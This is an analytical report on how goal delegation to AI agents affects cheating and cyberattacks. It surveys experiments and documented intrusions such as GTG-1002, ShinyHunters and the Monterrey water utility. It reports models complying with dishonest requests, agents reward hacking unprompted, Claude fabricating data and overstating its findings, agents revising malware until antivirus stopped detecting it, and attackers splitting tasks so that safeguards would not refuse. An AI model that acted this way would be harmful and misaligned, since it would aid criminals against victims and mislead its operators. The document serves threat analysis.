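The researchers then tried to make GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 refuse to cheat by adding a message to their instructions. Without one, Llama carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the others carried out 98%. The researchers tested three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put the message either in the system instructions, which a developer writes, or at the end of the user's request.

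GPT-4, the oldest of the four, became mostly honest with any of these messages. The three newer models still complied in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's request. That is the least practical place for it, because a person who wants to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding cheating. Banning a specific task also requires someone to foresee it. In the tax game, where the models were more cautious to begin with, all three messages worked on every model except Llama when placed after the user's request.

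These compliance rates are probably a poor guide to how models respond to requests to break into computers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers put much more effort into making models refuse cyberattacks than into preventing cheating on die rolls. Participants in RAND's trial ran into such refusals. The comparison with human agents also makes machines look more useful to criminals than they are relative to human accomplices. The human agents were ordinary members of the public, but a criminal can look for accomplices among people who have already committed crimes.

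Newer agents sometimes cheat when nobody has hinted at it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents two problems in a row, each with a record of earlier accepted work. On the second problem, 32% of agents cheated if both records were empty, compared with 70% if the first record showed an accepted cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the influence disappeared when the conversation wasn't carried over.

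A person who states only an outcome may therefore get a dishonest method they never suggested, and can truthfully deny suggesting it. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan points out that no one can tell from a log containing the request "maximize my profit" whether the user meant it innocently, which matters for proving legal intent.

### Responsibility and other people's opinions

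No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments of Köbis and colleagues yet. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, rechecked a related earlier study of how advice written by AI and by people affects honesty, and confirmed its main results.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied delegation where the person had no money to gain. In two experiments, 5,639 participants could choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven, or they could delegate the decision. They delegated significantly more often when an AI would decide than when another participant would. People rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. They may have persuaded themselves that AI was morally capable because it was convenient to believe so.

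However, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do a similar task themselves next time than delegate it, including most of those who had cheated. Delegation can also improve behaviour. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites evidence that people sometimes act more generously towards a group when an artificial agent acts for them.

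People who excuse their own cheating because they delegated it to a machine may not be excused by others. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In one of their two experiments, participants judged different ways of splitting £10 between two people. They considered the splits less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when the person did, but they did not rate how much the person who delegated was to blame. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if a machine had produced it, so the evidence on blame is mixed.

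### From die rolls to break-ins

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the dice, and the money came out of a research budget. The tax game had a victim, a charity that participants strongly supported, but the researchers used only written instructions there, so they never compared the dial with explicit rules in a setting where cheating hurt somebody. An attacker also risks prison, and making a request vague doesn't make arrest less likely. The experiments are good evidence that the form of an instruction can weaken people's reluctance to cheat, but we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for a serious crime.

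A simple model helps show whose behaviour might change. Suppose a person goes ahead when the gain, *G*, is greater than the moral cost, *C*, and that stating a goal instead of commands reduces the cost to a fraction *k* of what it was. The people who change their minds are those for whom:

*G* < *C* < *G*/*k*

Suppose the gain from acting is worth 10 and delegation halves a person's moral reluctance, measured on the same scale. Delegation then changes the decision only for people whose reluctance was between 10 and 20. People below 10, presumably including ransomware gangs and most hackers who work for a state, would have acted anyway, and people above 20 still refuse.

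Insiders are the most plausible example, because they already have access and their requests can sound like ordinary work. An employee who is about to leave might ask the company's agent to "put together whatever would help me in my next job". The agent could satisfy that request lawfully with a list of completed projects or unlawfully with the client database, and the employee doesn't have to say which one they are hoping for.

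I expect the effect to be weaker for break-ins by strangers, because the aim itself is usually incriminating. An outsider who tells an agent "Get me that company's client database" is also giving it a goal, but can hardly believe the request is innocent.

Hinting at a goal instead of stating it can also backfire. Agents in the software tests often failed when their instructions left out what the person really wanted, although changing a die roll is a much easier task. The agent may also cheat more than the person intended, so an employee who hints at a small favour could end up responsible for a large theft. Rahwan told Scientific American that, when told to cheat partially, AI sometimes struggled with the nuance and behaved more dishonestly than people did.

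Delegating goals might also affect hired operators. A manager who wants a competitor's prices can tell a contractor to find them, and the contractor can pass the same goal to an agent, so neither has to mention breaking in. An obedient agent replaces a human specialist who might have refused the work or reported it. Buyers may even prefer such an agent. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its record favoured dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

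If agents reduced the skill an attack requires and also made first offenders less reluctant, the two effects would multiply. Suppose 10,000 people have a grudge against a former employer, 5% of them are able to do serious damage, 2% are willing to, and ability and willingness are unrelated. Ten people are then both able and willing. If agents raised the able share to 50%, there would be 100. If delegating a goal also doubled the willing share to 4%, there would be 200.

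## What attackers have delegated in documented intrusions

Reports on real attacks describe which parts of the work attackers handed to AI and which they did themselves. The most detailed reports come from AI companies, because a company can read what its customers asked a model to do, while a victim's investigators usually see only the effects. But these reports have no comparison groups, and the companies choose which cases to publish.

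### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, but some coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, describes at least 30 breaches.

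The operators chose each target and entered it into a framework they had built around Claude Code. The framework then had Claude map the target's systems, look for weaknesses and sort stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to move further into it, and which data to take.

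These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. If the longer runs also had the longer reviews, the operator contributed about 3% to 5% of the combined working time.

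Operators who spend only a small share of the time on an intrusion can still need a lot of expertise. In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, an experienced person rescued a failed agent with a few suggestions. GTG-1002's operators needed to recognise false results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported having credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

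Building the framework took more skill than reviewing the results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. His estimate implies a large saving in labour, but it doesn't show that less skilled people could have run the campaign.

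GTG-1002 is also only a partial case of goal delegation. Instead of one broad aim, Claude received separate technical tasks without the wider context. The framework tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Most of the instructions resembled named subtasks or narrowly defined goals, and Claude chose the steps within each. This is somewhat like the hierarchical planners described earlier, in which an expert stores the overall procedure in advance, but Claude had much more freedom within each task.

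### Doubts about the 80–90% figure

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's account. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

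It is also unclear what the percentage measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that the full report applies it to tactical operations, while Anthropic's website applies it to the whole campaign. Anthropic inferred Claude's share from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, which don't show whether the work was difficult or routine. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

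That distinction could change the figure a lot. Suppose Claude performs 850 of a campaign's 1,000 actions and people perform the other 150. If ordinary software could have automated 700 of Claude's actions, only 300 actions would have needed a person in Claude's absence, and Claude performs half of those, compared with 85% of all actions.

Other critics doubted that Claude could have worked so well. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers got what they wanted from models when other users ran into refusals and nonsense. Murray suggested that Claude's false reports might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. This objection looks weaker now that newer agents have completed AISI's simulated networks without human help. A low success rate against major companies and governments is also weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows how many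 of those targets a human team would have breached.

Easterly's question about the baseline remains unanswered. MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue of attacks, but the entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, takes its description of the techniques from Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Who did what in five operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares four of them with GTG-1002. Anthropic describes the roles in some operations in more detail than others, so a few entries rely on its general finding that people still chose targets and reviewed results.

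| Operation | Who chose the targets | Who planned the steps | Who carried them out | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored espionage | People | People designed the overall sequence, and Claude planned within each task | Mostly Claude | Claude sorted the data, and people approved each major stage |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, theft and extortion | People, sometimes as a broad set | Mostly AI | Mostly AI | AI tested and summarised, and people handled the extortion |
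| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | People, one at a time | People designed the workflows, and agents revised the tools | Mostly AI, under direction | Agents monitored the tools, and people reviewed the stolen data |
| GTG-10007, a group that included undergraduates | People set the scope, and automated searches widened it | People designed the workflows, and a lead agent divided up the work | Agents, with people joining in during intrusions | Agents tested their work in a lab, and people used the output |
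| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | The hacktivist | The hacktivist and agents | Mostly agents | Agents vetted the findings, and the hacktivist published stolen data |

The ShinyHunters case comes closest to goal delegation. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to release it. Suspected affiliates of the group gave Claude general goals, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets. Claude then examined each system, wrote and ran programs, and kept working until it had finished. Anthropic says the operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered. After one affiliate broke into a software provider, the attackers extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work.

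General goals suit this kind of crime because data from many different companies can be sold or used for extortion. Another criminal operation in the same report, GTG-50020, had the much more specific goal of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. That fits the expectation that delegation helps opportunists more than attackers with one target, although a well-defended target is difficult for anyone.

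The ShinyHunters affiliates were not beginners, however, and already knew how to find buyers and put pressure on victims. One ran an online shop for stolen payment cards and ten servers that searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials developers had left inside. The same person accidentally exposed one of their own servers and several credentials, so their skills were uneven. The affiliates mainly lacked knowledge of each victim's systems, which an expert also lacks at the start.

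The Russian operation used AI mainly to speed up work that a state espionage service could already do. Anthropic links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. A person made each targeting decision, and agents then did much of the technical work and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected one of the operation's tools, agents revised the tool until the product no longer detected it. During this work, the operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions, and some scheduled jobs ran with no human involvement.

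Two of GTG-10007's operators were undergraduates in China, but they had relevant training, so the case is weak evidence that AI can replace it. They were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month, and parts of the operation continued while the operators were away. With AI, the students may well have achieved far more than they could have alone.

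The strongest candidate for a large gain in skill from AI is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search platform that combined stolen records with earlier leaks, so that users could search by name for people connected to a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious threats, but doesn't establish what the hacktivist could do before using AI. Designing software on that scale suggests at least some experience. The success rate of one in three also can't be compared with GTG-1002's, because a political party's website is usually easier to break into than a government agency.

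### Decisions that attackers kept for themselves

Across its cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the AI's work. Of the five skills an attack requires, attackers therefore delegated most of the execution and much of the planning, shared the judging of results with the AI, and largely handled victim selection and profit-making themselves.

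Attackers may keep a decision because an agent makes it badly or because they care about the outcome. A hacktivist who wants to expose one political movement has no reason to let an agent choose a different one. A criminal may want to negotiate a ransom personally because the money is the point of the crime. Attackers keeping these decisions therefore doesn't prove that making them required expertise.

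Delegation also wasn't necessary for serious harm. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the worst compromises, which shows that an attack's autonomy is a poor measure of its severity. It doesn't show that delegation makes attacks less effective, because skilled attackers may prefer to control important operations closely.

Anthropic argues that autonomy mainly changes the cost of an attack. For example, if an attack has a 10% chance of taking $2,000 from a company, its expected return is $200. That wouldn't justify $500 of skilled labour, but it would justify $50 of model use and supervision. An attacker who could already break into such companies would then have reason to attack many more of them. None of the operations in the September report depended on an entirely new kind of attack, which also suggests that the main changes were in labour, speed and scale.

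### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observations of these users' actions to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users asked for relatively less help with preparing malware and phishing, and more with work inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without needing more skill.

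They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. For changes in sampling to explain all of it, accounts in the higher risk categories would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. That is a large shift, but Anthropic was improving its detection throughout the year, and the sample includes only accounts whose activity the company could describe in enough detail. The trend is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

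The ARiES score combines the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero, but ARiES adds them. In a simplified version with three equally weighted parts, each scored from 0 to 1, a malicious user who has built working malware but has no known victim might score 0.8 for threat, 0.7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them and dividing by three gives 0.5, or 50 out of 100.

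Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, because it would want to notice that user before an attack. But the resulting score can't measure whether attacks succeed. Someone who asks for dangerous help and then fails could score as high as someone who breaks into a company, because potential impact counts as well as observed impact. Guru and colleagues state that the scores don't predict success.

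This matters for their most striking result on skill. They rated each user's technical sophistication and compared that rating with the rest of the user's total score. The correlation was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so sophistication accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user employed had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

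If AI lets unskilled people do dangerous things, the correlation between skill and risk should be weak. But there is no similar figure from before AI agents, so the correlation may not have fallen. Errors in rating sophistication would also weaken it. So would drawing the sample from banned accounts, because unskilled users who ask for nothing alarming are unlikely to be banned, and the sample therefore misses many cases in which low skill and low risk go together.

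The tasks users requested were more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 using 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework that linked GTG-1002's techniques into one operation. They expect such frameworks to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future, but warn that low-skilled people may also be able to build them.

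### Similar risk in chat windows and agents

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. Risk profiles did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, among users who worked only in the chat window, only through the API or only with agentic coding tools. If delegating goals to an agent made attackers much more dangerous, one might expect agent users to score higher.

The result is some evidence that delegation doesn't greatly change the kind of harm people attempt. About 170 accounts didn't use Claude Code, which is probably enough to reveal a big difference in average scores. But the result is much weaker evidence about whether delegation affects success, for three reasons.

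Most importantly, the score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeds. A chatbot user and an agent user who both want to steal a database may ask for equally dangerous help, but the agent user might be the only one who gets the data.

The interface someone used also doesn't show how much they delegated. A person can give Claude Code exact commands, and a person in a chat window can paste in a whole problem and ask for a solution, as many of the students in Tang and colleagues' study did. Someone using the programming interface may have built an agent. Suppose goal delegation raises a person's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and that 40% of Claude Code users and 20% of other users delegate goals. The two groups' average success rates would then differ by only 4 points.

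Selection could also hide an effect. Suppose 2% of malicious chat users and 10% of malicious agent users manage to do something serious enough to enter the sample. The accounts in the sample might have the same average score, even though agent users were five times as likely to get that far. The 80% figure can't show whether this happened unless we also know how many malicious users chose each interface.

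A useful follow-up would compare users of the same model by how broad their instructions were and whether their attacks worked. Anthropic has the conversations that show how broad the instructions were, but it often can't see what happened inside a victim's network.

### Stating a harmful goal reveals it

If an attacker openly states a harmful goal, the AI provider's safeguards can block the request, or its investigators can ban the account. An attacker who hides the goal has to present the work in another form, such as separate tasks that each look harmless. Dividing an attack into sensible tasks requires knowing how an attack works, which is the planning skill that delegation was supposed to make unnecessary.

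The invented figures below show how safeguards could restore an expert's advantage. In each case, the agent has a 50% chance of carrying out a sound plan.

| Approach | Safeguards let it through | Plan is sound | Agent carries it out | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone states the goal, no safeguards | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Anyone states the goal, with safeguards | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
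| Beginner hides the goal | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Expert hides the goal | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |

The beginner and the expert do equally well without safeguards, but when safeguards are in place, the beginner's best option succeeds 5% of the time and the expert's 27%. GTG-1002 fits the argument, since its operators hid the purpose of the whole operation from Claude and people did the hard work of building the framework.

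The argument has limits. Lying about the reason for a request may take less technical knowledge than dividing up a plan, and legitimate security testers ask for many of the same things as attackers. One expert can also build a framework that many beginners use. Anthropic found that several operations relied on public attack frameworks or versions of them, so each attacker didn't have to work out the planning from scratch.

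Exposure also matters only if someone notices in time. The ShinyHunters affiliates gave the AI general goals and still stole large amounts of data before Anthropic banned them. Some attackers use stolen AI accounts, so a ban sets them back less. Others avoid the provider by running open-weight models, which anyone can download. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected activity by a China-linked group that ran such models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor the requests.

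Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that GTG-1002 used Claude. She told CyberScoop that a state group could have built its own system, and suggested that GTG-1002 wanted people to notice. If she is right, the campaign is a poor guide to how state hackers behave when they want to stay hidden.

Safeguards seem to affect which models attackers use. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which are more capable than the models used in the September cases and have stricter protections. Limited access to some of those models may be part of the reason. Because the attackers used weaker models, the September cases could understate what the strongest ones would allow.

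### Reports from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Other companies described a smaller role for AI until late 2026. A month before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) found that a person was typically still involved and that fully autonomous agents weren't running campaigns.

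These conclusions conflict less with Anthropic's than they appear to. GTG-1002 also used mostly standard tools, and people approved its main stages. Microsoft described the typical attack, whereas Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable ones.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) offers little to compare on intrusions because its case studies mostly concern scams and covert influence campaigns. A summary of the same research, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. One provider might therefore see a few harmless-looking tasks while another sees the goal, and neither could tell how much of the operation the attacker delegated.

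In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. In September, according to SiliconANGLE, Google reported that a suspected criminal had used agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker built the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and the system fixed its own problems without an operator. But the attacker had broken into a cloud system before starting the agents, and Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

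That same month, Anthropic reported on operations that had run for hours or days with minimal human input. The two companies' findings may differ partly because Google's investigators also work inside victims' networks, while Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do. "Minimal input" is also a weaker claim than "fully autonomous".

Google reported an attack that met its higher bar in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that looked for weaknesses in widely used software and exploited them without human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. Its targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. This is the clearest exception to Anthropic's finding that people still made the key decisions.

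Someone still had to build and configure the system, and Google has not established how skilled that person was. As with GTG-1002, the expertise may have gone into the framework before the attack. Google expects such frameworks to spread because they are easy to use and extend. If Google is right, it will become harder to infer an attacker's skill from the skill of whoever built the framework.

### Attackers who don't appear in the reports

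Provider reports leave out people who tried to use AI in an attack and failed. Suppose 1,000 beginners and 20 experts attempt attacks with agents, and five from each group succeed. A report on the ten successful attackers would show as many beginners as experts, even though an expert was 50 times as likely to succeed. The reports also leave out attackers whom nobody detected, who may be unusually skilled.

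The few cases in the September report are enough to show that one person can use AI to attack dozens of organisations, and that criminals can use it to steal data from systems they don't understand. They can't show how often a beginner who tries this succeeds, and the skill claim depends on that success rate.

Companies also have a commercial interest in these stories. An account of Claude doing the work of ten hackers advertises how capable Claude is, and Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise said such hype is good for business. Google and Microsoft sell security services as well as AI. But AI providers also have reasons to play down misuse, because admitting that criminals used their products can embarrass them and invite regulation. These incentives are a reason to give more weight to the reports' specific observations than to their broad conclusions, though they don't make the reports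 false.

Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers" depends on the company's judgement that similar campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Neither that judgement nor Klein's estimate of a ten-person team is based on a comparison with people who attempted the same attacks without AI.

Anthropic's September report is easier to check than its account of GTG-1002 because it includes indicators of compromise. Microsoft had also reported in July on one of the methods in the Russian operation, which targeted hotel guests. Outside evidence like this can confirm that an attack took place, but only the conversation records could show how broad the attacker's instructions were or how often a person had to step in when the agent got stuck.

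## Attempts on industrial control systems

Most of the attackers in the AI companies' reports wanted data, money or access to a model. Someone who wants to stop a water pump or wreck a furnace has much more to do after breaking in. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run this equipment. These small industrial computers read sensors, compare the readings with the values operators have set, and adjust pumps, valves and heaters to reach those values. PLCs and the computers that supervise them make up an industrial control system.

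### From intrusion to physical damage

An intruder often starts in the office network, where staff read email and send bills. Getting from there to the controllers can be hard, because a well-run plant separates the two. The intruder then has to understand the physical process well enough to find a change that would do harm. The change also has to last, although the controller keeps trying to bring the process back to normal, protective systems act when readings become dangerous, and operators may notice and take over. The chance of causing damage is therefore roughly:

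P(damage) = P(reaches the controls) × P(finds a harmful change) × P(nothing stops it)

Suppose an attack must succeed at three steps to cause damage. It has a 50% chance of reaching the controls, then a 20% chance of succeeding at the second step and a 30% chance at the third, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance of damage is 3%. An agent that always reached the controls would raise it only to 6% if the other two chances stayed the same.

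Having to understand the industrial process has probably prevented more sabotage than any other step in an attack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues this from about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky reviewed for the second quarter of 2026. In one, an intruder altered the controls of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. An attacker can easily send a command to a controller but needs some knowledge of refrigeration engineering to choose one that will ruin a compressor.

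Malware aimed at Israeli water plants failed in the same quarter. Its developers had finished the code that spreads it but not the code that would operate the equipment, and a mistake in its targeting check made it delete itself. Kaspersky researchers described many such attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

An AI agent may have learned general engineering procedures from textbooks and manuals, but after breaking into a particular plant's systems, it would still have to find out details such as which controller runs which pump.

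### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into at least nine Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

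The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and gave Claude the broad task of gathering intelligence across it. The attacker had not previously planned to target industrial equipment. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that connected the utility's control systems to its office computers. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, but it recognised the server's purpose and rated it a valuable target because it might give access to the control systems. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and made many automated attempts to log in, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control system.

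Accounts differ on how much of this Claude decided. Dragos describes it as having "independently" identified the server, assessed its value and looked into ways of reaching the control system. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal until the server turned up, and that Claude tried to break into it when told to. Both accounts can be right if Claude proposed the target and the attacker approved it. The attacker would then have delegated the search for targets and much of the judgement about their value, but kept the decision to attack.

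The breadth of the request probably mattered, because many findings would count as useful intelligence and Claude therefore had reason to report anything that looked important. An attacker who had asked only for a list of customer databases might never have learned about the server.

According to Dragos, the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied it. Dragos therefore expects attackers to need less of this knowledge as models improve. But Claude relied on well-known techniques and added no new ability to attack industrial equipment. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos also said attackers can't currently use AI to carry out such attacks independently.

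The clearest gain was speed. Claude identified the server within hours of the attacker getting into the office network, and Dragos says a person would usually take considerably longer. Claude also wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program, and revised it during the intrusion when parts failed. The GPT models sorted the stolen information and turned it into structured reports in Spanish.

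The case supports only the claim that attackers may not need specialised knowledge of industrial control systems to notice an industrial target. The intrusion stopped at a login page, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done past it. Some commentators drew a stronger conclusion, including Ari Ben Am, a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need" such knowledge.

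The attacker may not have been a beginner. Gambit found that several organisations in the campaign were hacked manually, which suggests the attacker could already break into ordinary networks. As with the ShinyHunters affiliates, AI seems to have given someone with other skills knowledge of a particular kind of system.

### The August 2026 advisory

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were searching for poorly protected industrial controllers in the United States and using AI-written scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The targets included factories, energy companies and water utilities.

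The agencies had seen the attackers conduct reconnaissance, build and test tools, and read and write some data on controllers. They judged that the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later. The advisory mentions equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

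Reconnaissance of this kind is much more common than attempts to change anything. The company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from controllers between September and November 2025, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to write data came from one machine.

According to the advisory, AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to make such tools. The agencies don't say how skilled these attackers were or what they could have built without AI. They don't name a culprit either, but Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied US infrastructure and the controllers it uses. If hackers like these were responsible, AI may mostly have helped specialists work faster.

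The advisory also says little about goal delegation. Asking a model for a script is a named subtask, and the agencies describe nothing broader.

### Confirmed disruption and the part AI played

Attackers disrupted American water systems that summer. Dozens of utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The table lists these attacks with the other cases.

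| Case | Physical effect | Evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli food producer | Destroyed compressors | None reported |
| Monterrey water utility | None | Claude found the target and tried to get in |
| Controllers in the August advisory | None confirmed | AI wrote the attackers' scripts |
| US water utilities, summer 2026 | Pressure changes, brief suspensions of service and sewage floods | Not established |
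| British power plant, summer 2026 | Four-day shutdown, as reported by The Telegraph | Not established |

None of these cases has both confirmed physical harm and clear evidence that AI helped cause it. The water attacks come closest. Sabin reports that the AI-written script in the advisory targeted a kind of device that had played a key role in those attacks, but the shared target doesn't show that the attackers used AI when they disrupted a utility.

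The water attacks also show that an attacker doesn't always need to understand the process. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. As a result, some utilities briefly suspended water service and others had to deal with sewage floods. Locking operators out requires much less engineering than destroying a compressor. An attacker who would accept any disruption, like the opportunist described earlier, can do without much of the knowledge needed to sabotage a particular machine.

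Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that the activity in the advisory was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half is easy once the first is done. Tests of AI models provide some evidence on whether he is right.

### Attack plans on paper

In one of these tests, published in October 2026, Frenos gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to specific objectives, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The nearly 17,000 individual tests included 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan.

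| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% each |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, and a 90% success rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the differences between the best models and the rest are far too large to be chance. The strongest open-weight models scored 36.2% and 5.2%, so none of the three best models is open-weight. Frenos used a fairly simple harness and thinks a better one could have raised the scores.

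A plan that is sound on paper can still fail when someone carries it out, because the equipment may not match the description or, as at Monterrey, a password may be stronger than expected. Frenos also gave the models their information and objectives, so its test didn't measure whether they could gather the facts about a plant or decide what to do to it.

The spread in scores is hard to interpret because Frenos didn't name the models. A model may have scored low because its safeguards made it refuse, but outsiders can't check this by repeating the test on the same models. Frenos also sells security services to the companies that such results would alarm, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

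### Breaking into the controller

Cooling Tower, one of AISI's undefended networks, simulates an industrial attack in seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that the most recent models up to February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. By May, the later version of Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all seven.

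GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which failed just before then, got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Their failures therefore don't show whether they could have manipulated the controls.

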